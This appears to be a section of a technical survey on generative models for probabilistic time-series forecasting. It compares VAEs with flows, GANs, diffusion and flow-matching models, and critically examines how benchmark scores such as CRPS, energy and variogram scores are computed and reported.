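A normalizing flow uses one invertible function as both encoder and decoder. Each future corresponds to exactly one noise vector, so the variational bound equals the log-likelihood and the loss has no KL term to balance. However, the noise vector must be as long as the output. A 720-step forecast for 321 electricity customers needs 231,120 random numbers, whereas a VAE could summarise what the customers share in a few dozen.

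Sampling speed depends on how $f$ is built. In the autoregressive example, recovering the noise takes one pass because all the values of $y$ are known, but $y_2$ can be generated only after $y_1$. Flows of this type therefore train quickly but sample one component at a time. A coupling layer takes one pass in either direction because it leaves half of the components unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the other half. Early flow forecasters used a recurrent network or Transformer to step through time and a flow to model the dependence between channels at each step. MANF, a later model, generates the whole horizon at once.

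Flows have trouble with data that repeat exact values, such as sales counts. If a quarter of the values are exactly zero, making the density's spike at zero ten times narrower raises the average log-likelihood by 0.58, and each further tenfold narrowing raises it by the same amount. The usual fix is to add uniform noise to the counts. A VAE that learns its decoder variance has the same problem.

### Adversarial training

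A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator $G$, which maps the history and a noise vector to a future, and a discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that a given future is real. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x, G(x, \varepsilon))\big)\big].$$

A GAN's generator resembles a VAE's decoder and also produces a path in one pass. It needs no noise model for the outputs because the loss never evaluates a density. The Adversarial Sparse Transformer uses a discriminator that scores whole sequences, so training can penalise incorrect dependence between steps even when each step looks realistic on its own.

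GANs are hard to train and often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the possible outcomes. In the factory example, a generator that always reopens the factory produces realistic paths. The discriminator can learn to classify reopening paths as likely fakes, and the generator may then switch entirely to the other regime. A VAE's training objective penalizes mode collapse directly, because if the decoder never produced a closed factory, every training window with a closed factory would have an extremely low likelihood. A GAN provides no likelihood that could reveal the missing regime, so a forecaster has to look for it in the samples.

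### Networks trained only on a score

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) gives a network $g$ the history and a noise vector, and trains it to minimise the energy score of its samples. The method uses no encoder or discriminator. If the network is flexible enough and the data are unlimited, its samples follow the true conditional distribution. For a one-dimensional outcome, *Emputation* (2026) describes the fitted network as an approximation of the conditional quantile function.

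The network $g$ has the same form as a VAE decoder without decoder noise, but it is trained differently. A VAE uses an encoder to find values of $z$ that could have produced the observed future, because its loss scores each draw against that future separately. The energy score compares a group of draws with the outcome, so it does not matter which draw came closest. A model trained this way gives no likelihood. The noise-injected Transformer in *Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* applies the same idea to forecasting, with the score computed on whole paths.

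### Joint structure from a loss on marginals

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), is trained only on single-location scores. For each six-hour step, it draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into every normalization layer of a large graph network, which outputs 87 million values. The loss is the unbiased two-sample estimate of the CRPS at each location, variable and height, averaged over all of them.

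FGN's spatial structure was tested by averaging its forecasts over areas 120 to 3,828 km across and scoring the averages. Its CRPS was on average 8.7% better than that of GenCast, a diffusion model trained on the joint distribution. The improvement was 7.5% for the maximum over each area and 4.8% for wind speed, which depends on two separately scored components. A smaller version, with one network instead of an ensemble of four and no training on multi-step rollouts, still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

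Such a loss cannot guarantee that a model captures spatial correlation, since, as Alet and colleagues point out, a separate model for each location could minimise it without capturing any. They speculate that their network does capture it because 32 shared numbers leave the network so little freedom that modelling the dependence is the easiest way to get all the marginals right.

The factory example shows how the architecture can determine which of two equally scored forecasts a network learns. Suppose one random number $z$ drives both days and the network is trained on the CRPS of each day. A network that outputs the sign of $z$ on both days reaches the best possible score, apart from the small daily noise. A network that outputs the sign of $z$ on day 1 and the opposite sign on day 2 reaches the same score, although its factory is always open on one day and shut on the other. If the two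 days share the same weights, only the first solution is available. Sharing works here because the two days do move together. For the autoregressive series, however, a single random number that raises every step would produce the lockstep forecast, whose bound on the three-day total is too high.

Sharing random numbers across locations suits weather, because a number that makes a storm move slightly faster changes the wind, pressure and temperature consistently at many locations. Varying millions of locations independently with 32 numbers would require a far more irregular function. However, 32 numbers may be slightly too few. Some FGN fields contain honeycomb patterns that match the network's mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that a few more noise dimensions might remove them.

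FGN needs one pass per six-hour step, so a 15-day path takes 60 passes and just under a minute on one of Google's processors. This is eight times faster than GenCast, although each FGN network has about three times as many parameters and takes twice as many time steps.

### Diffusion as a deep VAE with a fixed encoder

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real future $y$, picks a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$, and mixes in normal noise:

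$$y^{(k)} = \alpha_k\, y + \sigma_k\, \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 = 1.$$

At the highest noise level, almost nothing of $y$ remains. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy future $y^{(k)}$, the level $k$ and the history $x$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(y^{(k)}, k, x)\|^2$. To forecast, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time.

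The noisy versions $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ act as a stack of latent variables, and the model has an evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(y \mid y^{(1)}, x) - \sum_{k=2}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y^{(k-1)} \mid y^{(k)}, y)\,\|\,p(y^{(k-1)} \mid y^{(k)}, x)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y^{(K)} \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

In the standard model, both distributions in each KL term of the sum are normal with the same variance, so the term reduces to a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. The usual loss drops the weights, which improves samples in practice, but the loss is then no longer exactly the bound.

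A diffusion model therefore resembles a VAE with $K$ latent layers, with three differences. The encoder is a fixed procedure for adding noise, so it has no weights and posterior collapse cannot occur. Every layer is the same size as the future, so the model does not compress the future into a short vector. All layers share one network, so each training update can use a single randomly chosen layer, but sampling has to go through all of them.

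One pass is not enough because the best guess from pure noise is the average future, which for the factory is the impossible path $(0, 0)$. Halfway through, at $\alpha_k = 0.5$, a noisy input of $(0.5, 0.5)$ makes the reopened factory more likely, and the best guess moves to about $(0.58, 0.58)$. At $\alpha_k = 0.9$, an input of $(0.9, 0.9)$ makes the reopening almost certain. The path settles into one regime gradually, with each step using the result of the previous one.

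TimeGrad, the first diffusion forecaster for multivariate series, applies this procedure to one time step at a time. A recurrent network summarises the past, and a diffusion model generates the next value of every channel, which is fed back into the recurrent network. CSDI instead masks the whole future and denoises all of it together, which avoids feeding back errors. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that sampling normally takes tens to hundreds of denoising steps. A model that forecasts one time step at a time repeats these for every step of the horizon. SpecSTG, a traffic forecaster, uses 50 denoising steps for each of 12 future steps, or 600 passes per path. TSDiff trains on whole windows with no forecasting task in mind and uses the history only at sampling time, to steer the denoising towards series that agree with it.

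### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces random denoising with a deterministic route from noise to data. Training pairs a real future with an independent noise vector, chooses a point on the straight line between them, and fits a network $v$ to the line's direction:

$$y^\tau = (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\, y, \qquad \min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(y^\tau, \tau, x) - (y - \varepsilon)\big\|^2.$$

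To forecast, the model draws a random noise vector, the only source of randomness, and follows $v$ from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$ in small steps. The map from noise to forecast is invertible, so the model has an exact likelihood in principle, but computing it requires adding up the divergence of $v$ along the path, which takes many more network evaluations.

The main advantage of a VAE is that it samples in one decoder pass, while flow matching needs many steps. This difference comes from how each method pairs noise with data. A VAE's encoder chooses a $z$ that suits each future, so the decoder can learn to map that $z$ straight to it. Flow matching pairs noise with futures at random, so at $\tau = 0$ the noise carries no information about the future and the best direction is $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - \varepsilon$. A single full step in that direction lands on the mean future from every starting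 point. Smaller steps preserve more of the spread. For the first value of the autoregressive series, which has mean 8 and standard deviation 1, a perfectly trained model gives the following results with Euler's method, the simplest solver.

| Number of equal steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the samples | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Yao and colleagues list 32 passes for TSFlow and 50 for Sundial, two flow-matching forecasters. *Probabilistic Forecasting via Autoregressive Flow Matching* (2025) applies flow matching to one future step at a time, so the computation it needs also grows with the horizon.

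### Starting from a better distribution

Standard noise is a poor starting point for a series whose level is far from zero. The first value of the autoregressive series follows $\mathcal{N}(8, 1)$, whose KL divergence is 32 from a standard normal but only 0.125 from $\mathcal{N}(7.5, 1)$, a slightly wrong forecast. A network that starts from the forecast therefore has much less to correct. A VAE with a learned prior uses the same idea in the latent space.

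*Conditionally Whitened Generative Models for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, introduces CW-Gen. The method first trains a network to predict the mean of the future series and, at each time step, a covariance matrix for the channels. The diffusion version subtracts the mean and divides out the covariance before adding noise, then reverses the operation on each generated sample. The flow-matching version draws its starting noise from the estimated normal distribution, which avoids inverting the matrices.

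They prove that the better start reduces the divergence from the data when the estimation errors are small relative to the squared size of the true mean. This condition can fail if the mean is close to zero or the estimates are poor. The covariance describes how channels vary together within one time step, and the noise at different steps remains independent, so the generative model still has to learn the dependence over time.

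The method was added to six existing models and tested on five datasets, with ten training runs each. Forecasts covered 192 steps on four datasets and 36 on the fifth, which is weekly. On ETTh1, CRPS fell from 0.724 to 0.488 for FlowTS, a flow-matching model, and from 0.472 to 0.440 for TMDM, a diffusion model. NsDiff, which already started from an estimated mean and variance, got slightly worse, from 0.407 to 0.431. TMDM also uses a deterministic forecast to set its noise distribution, as *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (2026) notes, so the gain is larger for models that start from plain noise.

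CW-Gen does not reduce the number of passes. All the models in the comparison used 50 sampling steps, except NsDiff, which used 20. The flow-matching calculation shows why a better starting distribution is not enough by itself. Even if the noise already follows $\mathcal{N}(8, 1)$, one step sends every draw to 8, and the standard deviations in the table stay the same.

TSFlow starts from noise that is correlated over time, like the series it forecasts. *MercerFlow* (Kuleshov, Serov and Zaytsev, 2026) works in coordinates where the components of that noise are independent, so a plain feed-forward network can replace a recurrent network or Transformer. It matched or beat TSFlow's CRPS on five datasets, used about 4.7 times less training memory, and took roughly a quarter of the time per pass through the data.

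### Measured inference times

Wei and colleagues compared the time TARFVAE takes to forecast a single ETTh1 series with times for five diffusion models. They copied the diffusion times from the paper that introduced mr-Diff, a model that generates a coarse trend first and then refines it. They ran TARFVAE on the same type of graphics card, but their table doesn't give the number of samples for the copied results. *SimDiff* (2025) gives a second set of times, for one sampling run of each diffusion model. All times are in milliseconds.

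| Model | 96 steps, Wei and colleagues | 720 steps, Wei and colleagues | 720 steps, *SimDiff* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARFVAE, 200 paths | 3.2 | 3.2 | – |
| mr-Diff | 8.3 | 21.6 | 10.9 |
| TimeDiff | 16.2 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| CSDI | 90.4 | 513.1 | 379.8 |
| SSSD | 418.6 | 2,516.9 | 886.6 |
| TimeGrad | 870.2 | 6,724.1 | 2,312.3 |
| SimDiff | – | – | 0.46 |

For 200 paths of 720 steps, the VAE took about a seventh as long as mr-Diff, and TimeGrad took about 2,100 times as long as the VAE. TimeGrad took 7.7 times as long when the horizon was 7.5 times as long, as expected of a model that generates one step at a time. CSDI runs the same number of passes at any horizon, but each pass processes more values when the horizon is longer.

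The two sets of measurements differ by up to a factor of four for the same model, and mr-Diff is faster than TimeDiff in one set but slower in the other. TimeGrad, SSSD and CSDI are slow in both. SimDiff's 0.46 milliseconds is below TARFVAE's 3.0 for a single path, but the times come from different papers and probably different hardware, so they show only that some diffusion models now run at a speed similar to TARFVAE's.

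### Cutting the number of passes

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early. *When Denoising Hurts* (2026) skips the last denoising steps, which removes 35 to 55% of the sampling computation. *OneCast* (2025) tested 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 sampling steps on forecasts of 192 time steps. Four sampling steps worked best overall, while a single step did well on two datasets but worse than four on the other three. *Seq-Flow* (2026) uses the overlap between successive forecasts of the same series. It adds some noise to a sample from the previous forecast and starts the next flow there, so the flow has only a short distance to cover and needs few steps.

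To sample in one pass, a network must learn where the full path from noise to forecast ends. MeanFlow does this by predicting the average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at one point. A single step at the average velocity takes each noise vector to its own endpoint instead of to the mean. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) applies this method to forecasts made window by window.

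*CoReFlow* (Chi, Zhang and Ma, 2026) trains a road traffic forecaster with a simpler loss. The network receives a point on the line between noise and data and learns to predict a later point on the same line. It produces a 12-step path in one pass, 67 to 163 times faster than three diffusion models. But when the input is pure noise and the target is the real future, this loss is plain squared error, so the best output is again the same mean for every noise draw.

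Their results fit that analysis. On the largest road network, the root mean squared error was 32.60 for one path and 32.56 for the average of ten. If the paths had varied as much as the real outcomes, the single path's error would have been about 35% larger than the average's. The CRPS was only 3% below the mean absolute error, whereas for a calibrated normal forecast it would be about a quarter below. CoReFlow is therefore close to a point forecaster on these data. Chi and colleagues relax the usual consistency requirement because they expect traffic to have one dominant outcome, and say the method works best in that case.

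Distillation keeps more of the distribution. Yao and colleagues train PathFM as an ordinary flow-matching model, then use it as a teacher. They divide the route into 20 intervals, and a student network predicts the velocities for all 20 from the starting point. The frozen teacher supplies the correct velocity at the intermediate points the student would reach. The student therefore learns to follow the route from a particular noise vector instead of jumping to the average future. In one set of experiments, the teacher's skill on single-step scores was 0.440 with ten passes, and the student's was 0.447 with one.

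Generating each path in a single pass also makes it practical to train on generated forecasts. PathFM's last training stage adds the unbiased CRPS of eight paths at each step and keeps the distillation loss, which preserves the dependence between steps. Adding the energy score of whole paths made no measurable difference, and adding the CRPS of the path's mean and maximum made the path scores slightly worse.

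PathFM generates 32 paths in 51.6 milliseconds on a modest GPU. This is not directly comparable with TARFVAE's 3.2 milliseconds, because PathFM is a pretrained network with 126 million parameters, while TARFVAE is a small network trained on one dataset. A flow model that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch on ETTh1 and distilled to one pass matched TARFVAE on path scores at 96 steps and beat it at longer horizons.

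The VAE therefore still has a speed advantage over diffusion and flow models that need dozens of passes, but not over distilled models or score-trained networks, which also need only one. It keeps a training advantage over distilled models because it reaches one-pass sampling in a single training stage, while the full PathFM recipe takes four, with two million flow-matching updates before distillation begins.

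## What the comparisons measure and what they show

The evidence that VAEs forecast well comes mostly from benchmark tables, nearly all of which report the CRPS at each step, averaged over the horizon. Changing the dependence between steps doesn't affect this average if the marginals stay the same, so a good average is no evidence that a model's sample paths are realistic.

### Scores for whole paths

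The energy score replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between whole paths, and equals the CRPS when the horizon is one step. It is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution has the best expected score. Some forecasters also use it as a training loss.

The variogram score compares how far apart pairs of steps are in the outcome $y$ and, on average, in the forecast's sample paths $X$:

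$$\mathrm{VS}(F, y) = \sum_{h<k} w_{hk}\Big(|y_h - y_k|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_h - X_k|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{hk}$ are often either all equal or smaller for distant pairs, and $p$ is usually 0.5. The CRPS of the sum is simpler because it is the ordinary CRPS computed on the totals of the sample paths.

The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts for the three-step autoregressive series. All three have the correct marginals. The variogram score here uses $p = 1$ and equal weights, because this version has a closed form.

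| Dependence in the forecast | CRPS, averaged over steps | Energy score | Variogram score | CRPS of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.698 | 1.351 | 3.34 | 1.80 |
| Independent steps | 0.698 | 1.380 | 3.62 | 1.86 |
| Lockstep | 0.698 | 1.397 | 3.36 | 1.81 |

The energy score ranks the forecasts correctly, but the differences are small. Assuming independence raises the score by only 2%, although the fuel bound then fails 13% of the time instead of 5%. Most of the distance between a sampled path and the outcome comes from the size of the deviations, not their pattern over time. The score is more sensitive when the future splits into regimes, as in the factory example, where assuming independent days raises it by about 17%. If the data have several channels in different units, the channel with the largest values dominates the distance.

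The variogram score is 8% worse for forecasts whose steps are independent, but only 0.4% worse for forecasts whose steps move in lockstep. It also does not measure the level of the series, because adding 5 to every value of every sampled path leaves all the differences, and therefore the score, unchanged. The score is proper but not strictly proper, and makes sense only alongside a score that checks the level.

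The CRPS of a path's sum depends only on the distribution of the total, so a forecast that swaps day 1 and day 3 gets the same score as the correct one. Papers on multivariate forecasting often report a "CRPS-sum" that adds up the channels at each step, not the steps of a path. It tests the dependence between channels, so a model with independent time steps can still do well on it.

### The error from a finite number of samples

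The usual sample estimate of the CRPS is too high because it counts each sample's zero distance to itself. With $S$ samples, and $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from the forecast, the excess is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X - X'|}{2S}.$$

The error grows with the spread of the forecast, so it favours narrow forecasts. With 20 samples, the normal forecast with the best expected score has a standard deviation 9% below the true one. With 100 samples, it is 2% below.

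Wei et al. scored the same trained TARFVAE with different numbers of samples. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the CRPS was 0.323 with 20 samples, 0.315 with 50, 0.313 with 100 and 0.311 with 200. This 3.7% drop comes entirely from the evaluation, and it is as large as many of the gaps between competing models in the tables below. Wu et al. and Wang et al. both use 100 samples, which inflates the score of a calibrated forecast by 1%.

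### Results at short and long horizons

The three most detailed sets of VAE results follow ProbTS, a 2024 benchmark that tests point and probabilistic forecasters under the same rules. The input history is 96 steps for most long-horizon tasks.

Wu and colleagues compared K²VAE with 11 baselines and trained each model five times. Four of the baselines are point forecasters that they modified to output a normal distribution: PatchTST, FITS (which works in the frequency domain), iTransformer (which treats each channel as one token) and Koopa (which uses Koopman theory). The other seven are generative. They include the diffusion models TimeGrad, CSDI and TSDiff, and three models that combine a recurrent network or Transformer with a normalizing flow. D³VAE, the only other VAE, appears only in the short-horizon table.

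At short horizons (24 steps for most datasets and 30 for exchange rates), K²VAE had the lowest CRPS or tied for it on seven of eight datasets, and CSDI was slightly better on the eighth, Electricity. K²VAE's lead was clear on solar power, where it scored 0.367 against 0.392 for CSDI and 0.769 for D³VAE. Elsewhere its lead was small. On ETTh1, it scored 0.256 and a recurrent flow model scored 0.258, a smaller difference than the variation of 0.008 between K²VAE's runs.

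Wang and colleagues compared VolDy-VAE with 12 baselines, adding K²VAE and the diffusion model NsDiff and leaving out D³VAE. Wei and colleagues ran TARFVAE under the ProbTS rules and took all the baseline scores from ProbTS. The next table combines the results at 720 steps, except for influenza, where the horizon is 60 weeks. The two baseline columns come from the VolDy-VAE paper.

| Dataset | Best point forecaster with a normal output | Best generative baseline | K²VAE | VolDy-VAE | TARFVAE |
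|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.318 (Koopa) | 0.360 (NsDiff) | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.318 |
| ETTh2 | 0.293 (Koopa) | 0.289 (NsDiff) | 0.280 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| ETTm1 | 0.295 (Koopa) | 0.323 (NsDiff) | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| ETTm2 | 0.229 (PatchTST) | 0.238 (NsDiff) | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| Electricity | 0.109 (iTransformer) | 0.096 (NsDiff) | 0.057 or 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| Traffic | 0.214 (PatchTST) | 0.207 (NsDiff) | 0.200 | 0.192 | – |
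| Weather | 0.133 (iTransformer) | 0.087 (CSDI) | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| Exchange rates | 0.074 (FITS) | 0.076 (NsDiff) | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Influenza | 0.211 (FITS) | 0.155 (flow model) | 0.142 | 0.130 | – |

K²VAE and VolDy-VAE beat every other baseline at this horizon. VolDy-VAE beat K²VAE on all nine datasets, by margins as different as 38% on ETTh2 and 1% on ETTh1. TARFVAE beat the best ProbTS result in 27 of 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, losing only on weather at 192 steps, where it scored 0.070 against CSDI's 0.068.

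Several of the gaps are tiny. On ETTm1, Koopa scores 0.295 and K²VAE scores 0.294, and each varies by more than 0.025 between runs. On ETTh1, Koopa and all three VAEs score between 0.310 and 0.318.

Point forecasters do much worse than generative baselines at short horizons. On ETTm1 at 24 steps, the best point forecaster scored 0.193 and the best generative baseline 0.139 (lower is better). At 720 steps the order is reversed, and no generative baseline comes within 9% of Koopa. Scoring each step separately suits a point forecaster with a normal output distribution, because it needs only a good mean and a reasonable width at each step to score well. At long horizons, there may be little else to predict in a seasonal series.

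The variation between training runs also understates the uncertainty in these scores, because every run uses the same test period. The exchange-rate data cover 7,588 days. If the last fifth is used for testing, it contains only two separate windows of 720 days. The ETTh1 test period contains four windows of 720 hours. Thousands of overlapping windows come from these few separate ones, so one unusual period can decide the ranking.

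TARFVAE's comparison with other generative models is weaker evidence that its forecast distribution is good, because it uses only squared and absolute error. TARFVAE's average rank over five datasets was 2.1, compared with 2.8 for mr-Diff and 4.1 for TimeDiff. NLinear, a simple linear forecaster, averaged 4.2, well ahead of CSDI (11) and TimeGrad (14.5). Wei and colleagues copied the other models' scores from the mr-Diff paper. They also copied most of the scores for recent point forecasters. TARFVAE's average squared error was lower than that of the best of these forecasters on ETTh2 (0.355 against 0.372) and higher on exchange rates (0.349 against 0.318).

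In their survey, Besher and colleagues compared representative methods from several families under one protocol, on univariate, multivariate and spatiotemporal forecasting. They measured point accuracy, probabilistic scores, calibration, sharpness and computing time. No family was best in every setting, and the preferred model depended on the criterion. Expressive generative models and pretrained models used without further training made very different trade-offs between accuracy and speed. This fits the ETTm1 results, where the ranking of two groups of models reverses between the short-horizon task, with a history of 24 steps, and the long-horizon task, with a history of 96.

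### Checking the width of the forecasts

Published scores allow a rough check of calibration even when a paper does not report how often outcomes fall inside the intervals. For a calibrated normal forecast, the ratio of the expected CRPS to the expected absolute error of the median is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, whatever the standard deviation. If the forecast's standard deviation is $k$ times the correct one, the ratio becomes

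$$\sqrt{1 + k^2} - \frac{k}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Forecast standard deviation divided by the correct one | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS divided by absolute error | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

A ratio well above 0.71 can therefore mean that the forecast is too narrow or too wide. The ratio also depends on the shape of the distribution, and is 0.75 for a calibrated forecast with the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution.

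TARFVAE's 32 ratios range from 0.80 on ETTh1 at 96 steps (0.311 against 0.388) to 0.94 on exchange rates at 720 steps (0.636 against 0.678). Narrow forecasts probably explain these ratios, since TARFVAE leaves out the decoder noise when it samples.

Part of the excess may come from how Wei and colleagues calculate the CRPS. They use sample quantiles on a grid of levels, and their formula counts half an interval too much at each end of the grid. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, a calibrated normal forecast would have a ratio of 0.75, and a finer grid would bring it closer to 0.71.

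The scores at different sample sizes give a second, independent estimate of the width. The bias formula predicts that going from 20 to 200 samples lowers the CRPS by $0.0225\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$. On ETTh1 the CRPS fell by 0.012, which implies an average distance of 0.53 between two samples. A calibrated normal forecast with the same absolute error would have a distance of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.388 = 0.55$. On exchange rates the CRPS fell by 0.011, which implies a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for a calibrated forecast.

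This estimate is rough because it relies on small differences between rounded scores. It suggests that TARFVAE's forecasts for exchange rates are about half as wide as they should be, while those for ETTh1 have roughly the right width on average. Forecasts with the right average width can still be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones, which would also raise the ratio. For a fuller check of calibration, Frion and colleagues recommend a spread–skill plot, which groups forecasts by their predicted spread and shows the actual error in each group.

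VolDy-VAE's ratio on ETTh1 at 96 steps is 0.77, although its 95% intervals contain 94.4% of the outcomes. So a ratio of 0.80 is weak evidence of a problem by itself, and a ratio of 0.94 is much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues report coverage only for VolDy-VAE with different scale heads, not for K²VAE or any other baseline, so we can't tell from their tables whether VolDy-VAE is better calibrated than its competitors.

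On ETTh2 at 720 steps, K²VAE's CRPS is slightly higher than its normalised absolute error (0.280 against 0.278). If the two scores use the same scaling, replacing the predictive distribution with its median would have improved the CRPS. For a normal forecast to score worse than its median, its standard deviation would have to be nearly three times too large.

### Conflicting and repeated figures

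K²VAE's score on Electricity at 720 steps is 0.057 in its own paper and 0.087 in the VolDy-VAE paper. K²VAE beats VolDy-VAE by 29% with the lower figure and loses by 8% with the higher one.

Wang and colleagues explain that some K²VAE entries were unavailable or inconsistent and that they reproduced these under the official settings. Two other conflicting entries changed from 0.054 to 0.084 for Electricity at 336 steps and from 0.088 to 0.188 for Traffic at 192 steps. Each new figure differs from the old one in a single digit and has the same margin of error, which would be an unusual coincidence if the new figures came from new training runs.

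The original figure of 0.057 is implausible in any case. If a normal forecast misses an outcome by $r$, its CRPS is lowest when its standard deviation is about $1.2r$, where the CRPS is $0.595r$. The ratio of CRPS to absolute error therefore cannot fall below 0.595 for normal forecasts, even if the standard deviation is ideal for every outcome. K²VAE's ratio on Electricity at 720 steps is $0.057/0.117 = 0.49$. Its forecasts are mixtures of normal distributions, so the limit does not strictly apply, but a mixture would need a very unusual shape to reach a ratio that low. With 0.087 in place of 0.057, the ratio is 0.74, which is typical.

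Correcting one entry does not solve the problem, because the K²VAE variants in the ablation tests have ratios between 0.44 and 0.50 on the same task, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 on ETTm1. The Electricity column of the ablation is therefore poor evidence about which parts of K²VAE help.

The baseline scores also provide less independent evidence than the number of tables suggests. For the ten baselines that the K²VAE and VolDy-VAE papers share, every CRPS at 720 steps is identical to three decimals. The margins of error match too, although Wu and colleagues describe five training runs and Wang and colleagues six. Some scores in both papers also match those in the earlier ProbTS, such as CSDI's on ETTm1 (0.291 at 192 steps and 0.322 at 336). A weak result for a baseline in one early experiment can therefore make several later models look good.

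PatchTST illustrates the problem. Its scores at 720 steps depend on who ran it:

| Dataset | PatchTST in ProbTS | PatchTST with a normal output, in the K²VAE paper | K²VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.397 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| ETTh2 | 0.252 | 0.304 | 0.280 |
| ETTm1 | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.294 |
| ETTm2 | 0.205 | 0.229 | 0.221 |

K²VAE scores worse than the ProbTS version of PatchTST on ETTh2 and ETTm2, but the K²VAE paper shows K²VAE ahead of PatchTST on both. ProbTS appears to have scored PatchTST as a point forecast with no spread, in which case the CRPS equals the absolute error. An ideal normal spread would then lower PatchTST's scores by 29%, to 0.178 on ETTh2 and 0.145 on ETTm2. Both scores would be better than those of K²VAE and TARFVAE, and the ETTm2 score would also be better than VolDy-VAE's. A real model would not achieve the full reduction, but adding a normal output should not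 make the scores worse, as it did in the K²VAE paper.

TARFVAE's own scores also differ between protocols because the scales differ, so only scores from the same protocol are comparable. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, its CRPS is 0.311 on standardised data and 0.254 under the ProbTS rules. On exchange rates at 720 steps, the two scores are 0.636 and 0.068.

Even within one protocol, small choices in the code can change the result. Wu and colleagues point out that some earlier evaluations discard the last incomplete batch of test windows, which makes the score depend on the batch size. They kept all the windows for every model.

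### Who tested the dependence between steps

None of the three papers behind the tables reports an energy score, a variogram score, the CRPS of a sum or the likelihood of whole paths. The closest measure is VolDy-VAE's correlation between neighbouring standard deviations, which does not test the forecast values.

Wang and colleagues chose the CRPS because it applies to both normal distributions and samples, whereas likelihoods are not available for every model. The energy and variogram scores can also be computed from samples alone. Wang and colleagues already draw 100 samples for each sample-based model, so evaluating the paths with these scores would require no further training.

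The VAE forecasters that have had some test of their joint behaviour come from other fields. Sicks and colleagues computed a joint likelihood for stock returns, and Zhong and colleagues checked the accumulated spread of cyclone tracks. Both tests showed weaknesses in the joint forecasts.

The most direct test for general time series is the comparison by Yao and colleagues, which covers one dataset and one VAE. On ETTh1, a flow model matched or beat TARFVAE's path scores. K²VAE and VolDy-VAE have no comparable results, although there is more reason to doubt their joint distributions because their encoders use only past data and their decoder noise is independent.
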